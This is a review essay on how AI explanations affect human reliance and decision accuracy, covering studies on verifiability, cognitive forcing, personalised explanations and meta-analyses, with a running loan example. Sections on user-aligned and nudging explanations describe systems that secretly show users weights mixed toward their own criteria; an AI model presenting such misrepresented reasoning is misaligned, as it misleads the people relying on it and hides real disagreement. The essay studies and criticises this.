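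Contradictions make an explanation worse by any normal standard, but they gave readers a reason to doubt wrong answers. If developers remove contradictions by improving only the writing, readers will have fewer signs that an answer is wrong. Improving the model's reasoning would also reduce the number of wrong answers.

### Two assessments that agree

People may also look for agreement between several pieces of advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from photographs, once from technical specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the overall recommendation, and half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

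| | Overall advice only | With separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | | |
| Followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, participants took this as confirmation, although in this experiment agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. They became more willing to follow the AI and less likely to catch its mistakes. Disagreement did not make them more cautious. The interface did not tell them what a disagreement meant, and each written explanation covered only its own assessment, so participants did not learn why the assessment based on the photographs differed from the one based on the specifications.

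Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. If a loan officer asked one language model for two opinions on Lind and both advised rejection, the second might also add little evidence. The researchers deliberately made agreement uninformative in this experiment, and it could be more informative in practice. But participants relied on it without any way to know how informative it was.

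### Visual puzzles and law-school logic

Written explanations sometimes improve accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, found a large benefit on questions from the American law school admission test but no clear benefit on visual puzzles.

In the puzzles, people had to find the missing panel in a grid of patterns. An initial experiment with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw the answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose significantly after the answer, from 37.0% to 49.8%, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose significantly after the explanation. These figures combine both kinds of explanation, so the increase in confidence cannot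 be attributed to the written explanations alone.

Cohen and colleagues then assigned another 100 people to five groups for the puzzles and 80 people to four groups for the logic questions, with 20 in each group. Everyone answered ten questions. In the groups that had an AI's help, the AI was right on six of the ten.

| Support | Correct on puzzles | Correct on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | – |
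| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | – |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, the forms of AI support did not differ significantly. People who read a written explanation followed the AI's correct answers 84.2% of the time, but when the AI was wrong they found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The groups had different puzzles, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models, so part of any difference could be due to the puzzles.

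On the logic questions, people who read the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Since they improved on both, they were not just accepting the AI's advice more often. The improvement in correcting wrong answers is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for it as for overall accuracy.

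Cohen and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims about the puzzles. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that probabilities were significantly better than explanations, both for accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes. They supported this with an overall test of six groups. One had no AI and did far worse than the rest. Another was a policy rather than a group of people. It used the AI's answer when that was well ahead of the next option and the person's answer otherwise. They calculated its score of 69.5% from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities. The current version treats this policy only as a point of comparison and reports no significant difference between the forms of AI support that people used.

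They also describe ratings of trust and clarity as poor predictors of performance. The initial experiment fits this view, since confidence rose but accuracy did not. The two larger experiments do not fit it, because the forms of support that people rated highest for trust and clarity also had the highest accuracy. These were probabilities on the puzzles and the language model's explanations on the logic questions.

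Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the form of the problem. Someone who reads about a visual pattern has to turn the words back into shapes and positions, which takes effort. A logic question is already in words, so the explanation can use the same terms and the reader can check it against the question. This kind of fit is between the explanation and the task rather than the reader.

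But the content of the explanations differed too. The researchers asked the language model to justify only its chosen answer for the puzzles, but to comment on every option for the logic questions. The explanations for the logic questions were therefore closer to the evidence for several options that Le and colleagues had tested with house prices, which also helped people reject wrong advice. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues had found no overall gain on questions from the same law school test when people read an argument for the recommended answer.

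The two experiments by Cohen and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they differed in both the task and the number of options discussed. Researchers could test the explanations by giving one group an argument for the recommended answer to each logic question and another group a comment on every option. If only the second group improved, the benefit would come from comparing options rather than from matching a verbal explanation to a verbal problem.

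## Explanations matched to the individual reader

Ahn and colleagues found that some readers judge an explanation partly by whether it matches their own criteria. Buçinca and colleagues' system predicted what a typical person would choose. A developer could instead learn each loan officer's criteria from her past decisions and write explanations to suit her.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

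Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people begin by projecting their own beliefs onto an AI, so they expect it to decide as they would. When they see its explanation, they compare it with the explanations they would give themselves. If it looks like their own reason for a certain answer, they think it more likely that the AI gave that answer. With two possible answers, A and B, the theory amounts to Bayes' rule:

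odds of A after the explanation = odds of A before × [ P(explanation | A) ÷ P(explanation | B) ]

Here P(explanation | A) is the probability that the reader would herself give this explanation for answer A. Suppose a loan officer has not yet seen the system's advice on Nora Lind. She would approve the loan, so she puts the chance that the system advises rejection at 30%. She then sees an explanation that emphasises existing debts. She would be four times as likely to give this explanation for a rejection as for an approval, so her odds that the system advises rejection rise from 30:70 to 120:70, which is a probability of about 63%.

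To test the theory, the researchers asked people to predict how an AI had labelled 89 images, choosing between the correct label and one other for each. Of these people, 41 saw only the images, and 46 also saw highlighting of the areas that had influenced the AI. Another 137 people outlined the areas they thought mattered for one of the labels, which showed what explanations people would give.

Without highlighting, participants expected the AI to choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only 30 of the 89 images. They found the images easy and assumed they were easy for the AI too. Highlighting raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. The theory's predictions correlated closely with participants' choices (ρ = .86), including for the 33 images where highlighting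 made people's predictions worse.

People may project their beliefs onto a system more when they know the subject well. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, participants without explanations did this more when they were more familiar with the categories in the images. An experienced loan officer might therefore be quick to assume that a system judges applicants as she does.

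If the theory is right, an explanation can be useful because it differs from the one the reader would have given. When the highlighting is in an unexpected place, she can see that the AI used something she would not have used. Editing the explanation to match her expectations would hide this from her. However, participants in these experiments only predicted the AI's answers and did not decide whether to accept them.

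### Changing the displayed criteria

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested what happens when the advice stays the same and only the explanation moves towards the reader. Their 167 participants first made decisions without help, from which the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main phase, participants made 50 decisions. Each time they answered, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and answered again. The explanation displayed a mixture of two sets of weights:

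displayed weights = α × the reader's weights + (1 − α) × the AI's weights

At α = 0 participants saw the AI's real criteria, and at α = 1 they saw their own criteria. The researchers varied α at random, with ten decisions at each of five levels, and told participants about the adjustment only afterwards.

For a small example, take three of the inputs to Lind's estimated risk and a loan officer who cares mostly about job stability:

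| Input | AI's weights (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.75 | Officer's weights (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt payments | +9 | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Eight months in current job | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 |
| No missed payment in six years | −6 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Total | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 |

At α = 0.75, for instance, the weight for debts is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3. The three weights have the same total in every column, so the full table would still add up to a 31% risk and the officer would see no sign of the change. At α = 0.75 she would believe the system advised rejection mainly because of Lind's short time in the job.

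The effect on participants depended on the task. When they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once their own criteria made up at least 75% of the mixture. Agreement also rose significantly when they predicted whether someone would want a second date, and it was already higher at 25%. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. The researchers also report that alignment made participants "more uniformly susceptible" to the AI's influence.

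The adjusted explanation gives people no new information about whether the advice is right, because it replaces part of the AI's reasoning with criteria they already had. More agreement could still mean that people accepted more right advice, but any gain in accuracy would have to come from following the AI more often in general. The result for reoffending is only partly reassuring, because people who trust a system more may rely on it more later, and participants in an online experiment were not making decisions about real defendants.

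Once participants knew about the adjustment, their acceptance of it depended on the stakes. For predictions about reoffending, 71.8% found it unacceptable, but participants were more tolerant in the dating task. Their views on disclosure varied less between tasks. They broadly expected disclosure in every task, and for reoffending, 95.2% called it necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory.

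### Sharing a person's reasons but not her decision

Agreement about reasons and agreement about a decision can come apart, and *Position*, the survey in which most people could imagine preferring an AI with human-like reasoning, did not separate them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* does. In this study, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a questionnaire about their values and then read advice on eight everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. Someone who valued caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

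| What the adviser shares with the reader | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. They picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The preference for the first adviser over each of the others was significant. The researchers suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it starts from something they care about.

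The result may have another explanation, because the researchers inferred participants' decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some participants who valued friendship may have wanted to stay at home, and for them the adviser that supposedly disagreed was justifying what they already wanted to do. The study also measured whom people would ask, not whether the advice changed their minds or improved their decisions.

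The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would do. Their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both, leaving no adviser significantly ahead. Participants declined all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who could draft a message and 38% about who could act for them. Disagreement may be easier to tolerate when consulting an adviser because the person can still reject the advice.

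### Agreeing when the reader is confident

A developer can also match the advice itself to the reader. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) start from the premise that an AI helps most if it is right where people are weak, but that people may stop listening to it if it contradicts them where they feel sure.

In their model, a decision-maker keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's advice with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases in which the AI agreed with her. Suppose a loan officer is confident about 60 of 100 applications. If the AI agrees with her on 54 of them, or 90%, she will accept its advice on an average of 36 of the other 40. If it agrees on only 42, she will accept its advice on an average of 28. An AI that disagreed with her more often when she was confident, even to correct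 her mistakes, would therefore have less influence when she was unsure.

Amin and colleagues trained one model to imitate people on cases where people are confident and another to find the right answer on cases where people are not. For each case, the system gives the advice of whichever model is more confident. They prove that, under certain conditions, a single model cannot do both jobs as well as two specialised ones. They tested the system on images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse.

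| Type of AI | AI alone | Person with AI (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model aligned with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model that complements people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between aligned and complementary models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone were right 65.1% of the time. Switching gave the best joint result, but the researchers simulated the decisions instead of giving people advice. They used data on how people had labelled 500 images and assumed that agreement creates trust. The switching system was also more accurate without the simulated person, so there was no synergy. Part of its advantage over the standard model probably came from giving better advice.

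Another drawback is that the aligned model learns to repeat a person's judgments, including her confident mistakes. This does no harm in the simulation, because a confident person there never changes her answer. But a real loan officer might reconsider if the system gave a different answer, and might take a matching answer as independent confirmation.

### Cognitive style and need for cognition

Other researchers have tried to match explanations to the way people process information. In *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds, identified 12 birds before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The suggestion was right half the time. Some participants read an explanation in words and others saw the three most similar photographs. Half of the explanations were faulty; one text, for example, mentioned a grey head on a species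 that does not have one. A questionnaire measured whether participants had a verbal style, a visual style, both or neither.

Participants with a verbal style were more accurate with text, while those without one were more accurate with photographs (p = .044). A similar pattern for RSR was only marginally significant (p = .081), and there was none for RAIR. But verbal readers depended more on the text being correct. They identified 63.5% of the birds when the text was correct and 51.0% when it was incorrect. The drop for visual readers was about half as large, from 50.0% to 44.0%.

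This looks like a danger of matching, since people may examine an explanation less critically when it suits them. However, faulty photographs also harmed verbal readers the most, so the match may not be the cause. The evidence is weak in any case, because Spitzer and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses and counted p-values below .1 as significant, and only 69 people read text explanations, divided among the four styles.

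Expertise had a clearer effect than style. Experts were more accurate with the AI than novices were (p = .002). Experts also had a higher RAIR with photographs than with text, while novices had a higher RAIR with text. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that photographs made the task harder for novices, who had to identify the birds in the examples as well as the one in question.

Need for cognition, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking, has not reliably predicted how people respond to explanations. Cau and Spano divided the 288 participants in their loan experiment into groups with high and low need for cognition. When they saw explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the decisions. Both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and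 Spano had expected the low group to care more about the AI information than the explanation.

Earlier results that Cau and Spano review also conflict. In one study of music recommendations, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and those with a high need less confident, but a follow-up found no such effect. People had to open the explanations in the first study, while the follow-up always showed them. Unlike the follow-up, Cau and Spano's reanalysis of loan and job applications found that need for cognition mattered for some of the AI's wrong advice.

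Measuring more traits has not helped much. Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, recorded the age, gender, education, personality and machine learning experience of 149 people. Participants then judged eight people's incomes, first alone and then with a model's prediction and SHAP weights. The traits had few linear effects on how people used the AI. An earlier team had found no significant effects and warned of a "rabbit hole of personalization". Khadar and colleagues had hoped better questionnaires would give a clearer answer. Exploratory analyses suggested some patterns, such as a link between conscientiousness and changes in confidence. But everyone in the main study had passed a test of machine learning knowledge, so the results may not apply to people who know little about it.

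People also differ in the kinds of explanations they prefer. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) links a preference for specific over abstract explanations to how deliberately a person thinks. The study examined preferences, not decisions.

### Personalisation and hidden disagreement

The argument for personalised explanations is that readers know different things. A loan officer who has never heard of "component 4" cannot question advice based on it, but she could question the same advice if it were explained in terms of debts and income. If the system also has a record of her criteria, it can show where its weights differ from hers, so she does not have to check a long list of numbers herself. The difference between experts and novices in the bird experiment gives this argument some support.

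A sceptic could still object to most personalisation, because designers can adapt an explanation to what a reader knows without adapting it to her personality or opinions. Knowledge is easier to test, and the traits researchers have tried so far do not reliably predict who will benefit from which explanation.

Adapting an explanation to a reader's opinions can hide the reader's disagreement with the AI where seeing it would be most useful. Suppose the officer who cares about job stability knows that Lind paid off her largest debt last week. The AI's real weights, with 9 points for debts, would show her that the advice depends heavily on an outdated figure. In the version with α = 0.75, debts count for only 3 points, so she might decide that the repayment hardly matters and reject the application. She might also think the system had confirmed her view of short employment, when much of that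 emphasis came from her own past decisions.

Some researchers defend steering when it leads to better decisions. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) examines a system that automatically biases its explanations for this purpose. The system helped users who followed its nudges, but some who trusted the AI too little chose the opposite of what it suggested. Steering people towards a system's advice helps only when the advice is right. If the developers knew which recommendations were wrong, they could correct them instead of adjusting the explanations.

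A better defence is that personalisation does not require changing the AI's weights. The system could use the officer's criteria as a point of comparison:

> You usually give most weight to time in the current job. The system gave more weight to existing debts (+9 points) than to time in the job (+6 points). Please check that the debt figure is up to date.

This explanation is personal and faithful, and it draws attention to the disagreement. Advisers that shared people's reasons but not their decisions were popular, which suggests that readers might accept such disagreement, at least when they can still reject the advice. A developer could still steer the officer by choosing which true statements to include. Readers often overlook omissions, so the officer would also need access to the full list of weights.

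## Whether the reader can check the advice

Some researchers think that explanations improve decisions when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task without help, whether or not they resemble human reasoning. An explanation that does resemble human reasoning may also be easier to check, because the reader knows its terms, so this view often leads to the same predictions as the view that the resemblance itself helps. The predictions differ for explanations that are clear and familiar but give the reader no way to find out whether the advice is right.

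### The argument from verifiability

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, try to explain why so few experiments have found synergy between people and AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. To do better together than either would alone, people have to accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. If they accept everything, they are only as accurate as the AI, and if they ignore everything, they gain nothing from it.
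2. They can do this only if they can verify an answer, which means finding out whether it is correct, without having to solve the whole problem themselves.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which does not establish that the answer is correct.
4. Most explanations therefore do not produce synergy. The exceptions are those that make verification cheap.

Suppose a reader has to decide whether 8,633 is prime, and an AI answers that it is not, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding these factors by hand could take two dozen divisions, but the reader can confirm the answer with one multiplication. If the AI had instead explained that it gave most weight to the last digit, the reader would know something about how it works but would still have to do the divisions.

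In Fok and Weld's maze example, the AI answers that there is a way through and highlights a path, and the reader checks whether the path crosses a wall. The check can confirm the answer but not refute it, because there may be another way through even if the highlighted path crosses a wall. A small change to the question can also make the explanation much less useful. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a path to the recommended exit is little help. Fok and Weld expect the reader to need the shortest path to each exit. This may be why comments on every option helped people with the law-school logic questions.

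To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in only five, including mazes and factual questions, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy, including the meal and apartment price tasks. In the remaining three, people did about as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. This classification fits the results of all 29 tasks, but Fok and Weld made it themselves when the results were already public. The five successful tasks may also have had other things in common.

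The second step also seems too strong. The similar cases in Chen and colleagues' think-aloud experiment helped people reject wrong advice without proving any answer right or wrong. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, and that an explanation can help by revealing a serious flaw. They think this is rare because an AI often has plausible reasons for a wrong answer. A careful reader may also reject good advice if the AI's reasons for it are bad.

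Nobody can fully verify advice about a loan. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications, one of whom defaults while the other repays, so no explanation based on the applications could show which borrower will default. The loan officer can still verify some of the facts behind the advice on Nora Lind, for example by comparing the $900 a month in debt payments with a recent bank statement. This is easier if the explanation shows that this figure mattered most. But even if the figure is correct, the officer does not know whether the system gave it the right weight.

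Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness. An AI may have solved a maze without tracing the path it highlights, but the reader can still check that path. A full list of a large model's weights may be perfectly faithful but far too long to check. They add that, over many decisions, faithful explanations may help people learn what the AI can do.

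### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give a formal proof that an explanation cannot help the rational reader from Guo and colleagues' earlier framework if she already sees everything the AI used. Let X be the facts of the case, Ŷ the AI's advice and Z the explanation, and let R be her average score with the information in brackets. Then

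R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ) = R(X)

A rational reader learns nothing new from the advice or the explanation, because the system computes both from facts she already has. If she saw the number 8,633, for example, she would not need anyone to tell her its factors.

An explanation can still help real readers by correcting their mistakes or saving them effort. It can also give a reader new information if the AI used facts she has not seen, such as hundreds of account records. But if a loan officer has Lind's whole application in front of her, the feature weights can only help her make better use of it.

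Before testing an explanation, researchers can estimate how much it could help. They calculate how well the rational reader would do with the facts of each case, and compare that with how well she would do if she knew only people's unaided decisions. The difference is the most that any explanation could add to what people already know. Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier study of fake hotel reviews and to Bansal and colleagues' earlier study of beer and book reviews.

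People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so their accuracy had room to improve. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). But highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the improvement may not have come from the explanations' content. In the beer and book reviews, explanations changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in either direction, and they contained little information that people's own decisions did not already reflect.

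Guo and colleagues also dispute the argument from verifiability. They point out that an explanation can be useful without revealing the right answer if it changes how people use other information. For instance, a notice that the AI is often wrong does not verify any particular answer, but it may lead an officer who knows Lind's employer to trust her own judgment.

### Weighing the effort of checking

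Even when people can check advice, they may decide it is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often such a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can accept the advice, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the advice, and they tend to choose whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the least effort.

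A simple inequality illustrates the choice. Let v be the value of a right answer, e the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, t the cost of doing the task alone and c the cost of checking an explanation. Assume that checking always reveals a mistake, and that the person then does the task correctly herself. Checking is better than accepting everything if

c + e × t < e × v

The left side is the effort of checking each answer plus the effort of doing the task whenever the AI is wrong, and the right side is the value of the mistakes she corrects. Checking is also better than doing every task alone if c + e × t < t.

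Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. The table shows what a person would gain on average from each maze, after subtracting the cost of her effort. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Accept the advice | Do the task alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze (t = 15), easy explanation (c = 2) | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Hard maze (t = 15), hard explanation (c = 12) | 40 | 35 | 35 |
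| Easy maze (t = 3), easy explanation (c = 2) | 40 | 47 | 47.4 |
| Hard maze, easy explanation, right answer worth 1 cent | 0.8 | −14 | −4 |

The explanation makes a real difference only in the first situation. When the explanation is hard to follow or the reward is tiny, the person does best by accepting the advice. When the maze is easy, she can find the AI's mistakes almost as easily without an explanation.

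### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was the route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

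The table shows the reductions in overreliance in the first four studies, with 95% credible intervals. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points, and a larger number means a larger reduction.

| Participants | Comparison | Reduction in overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Highlighted route instead of no explanation | Easy mazes: 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17); medium: 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08); hard: 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
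| 340, half of them from the first study | Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium mazes: 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78); hard: 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 286, all but 31 from the first two studies | Highlighting that stops or turns blue at a wall | Largest when it turned blue: nobody accepted a wrong answer |
| 114 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

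The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions for the same route were no better than no explanation at any level of difficulty. The result for the blue highlighting is striking, but it comes from only 15 people.

In the fifth study, 76 people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits, or also see an explanation and receive fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits to see a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones (5 to 29), and about 19 more to see a highlighted route than to see written directions (10 to 28). This suggests that people notice how much effort an explanation saves them.

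The mazes were ideal for checking because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A language model's rationale for bad advice may contain no visible mistake, and for many tasks, checking an explanation takes about as long as doing the task. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos says "maybe we need to build some" explanations that are much easier to check.

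Higher rewards do not always help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in images of virtual creatures. Some could earn a £1.50 bonus and were told that the disease was mild. Others could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to get it, and were told that the disease was life-threatening. With the AI's help, the higher-stakes group took longer over each decision but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong advice.

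This group was small, but the result is compatible with the maze studies. Johnson's participants received recommendations without explanations, so they had no easy way to check the advice. A larger reward gives people a reason to look for mistakes but does not help them find any. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure.

### Making people think before they accept

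Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

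| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. On meals where the AI was wrong, people given cognitive forcing still did much worse than those who had no AI. The explanations gave the estimated carbohydrates and flavour of each replacement, but the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient in the photograph. People had to look at the meal again to notice such a mistake.

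Participants also found the systems with cognitive forcing significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted these systems slightly less (3.72 versus 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 versus 3.78), but these two differences were not significant. Across all the designs with AI support, people who trusted the AI more or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design with the best ratings could therefore choose the one that leads to more overreliance.

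When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped people choose the right ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%.

### Evidence within easy reach

A system can also make its advice easier to check by showing the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. They could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. With a click, they could view two documents that the AI had used, without leaving the window. One group also read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why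 it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

Participants distinguished fairly well between the AI's right and wrong verdicts, using 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how well they did this. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents, whereas most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a link to a source. Placing the documents next to the verdict may explain the difference, although the time limit and instructions also differed.

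People partly relied on written explanations instead of the evidence. Of those who saw an explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw none. The explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts, perhaps because people could still open a document when an explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more (r = .26) and the evidence less (r = −.29).

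Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so the experiment does not show how much the documents improved decisions. Checking advice against a document also works only if the document is reliable. Warren and colleagues left out the documents' sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to judge the documents anyway, and took statistics as a sign of quality.

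### Explanations that people skip or avoid

Many people hardly look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Most of the 283 people in the analysis also saw an explanation, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

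The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. But this was the easiest case, and the AI's suggestion had matched everyone's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer. This saves effort, but it makes them unlikely to discover a mistake that they and the AI have both made.

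People were right 75% of the time when they gave their final answer in less than two seconds and 67% when they took more than 20, probably because they spent longer on harder cases. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's 73%.

Other people avoid explanations because of what they might learn. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and chose which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations when they could. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the prediction and to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might mention race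 or gender. This difference almost disappeared when the explanation contained arbitrary details instead. These participants seem to have wanted to avoid learning that a profitable choice might be discriminatory.

A second experiment suggests that people also underestimate how useful an explanation can be. An AI had labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that would reveal whether this was the reason. They then learned that the applicant had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since they could disregard the label if it was based on the gap in employment, but they offered 25.6% less for it. They offered more only after the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

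The cost-benefit account has a problem if it assumes that people correctly judge the benefits of reading an explanation. A loan officer who knows that the applicant, Lind, has paid off a debt has especially good reason to look at the feature weights, but she may think she doesn't need the explanation because of what she already knows.

### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, so that different tasks can be compared.

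On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result.

The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the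 AI. This would fit the argument from verifiability, since a reader needs some knowledge of a subject to check advice about it.

The finding about explanations is an average over very different experiments. Explanations that helped in some experiments could have harmed decisions in others. The analysis included too few studies to test how explanations interact with other features, and it covers little of the recent work on written rationales from language models.

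### Explanations with and without outcome feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that only ten included outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after each case or at intervals.

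| Studies | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

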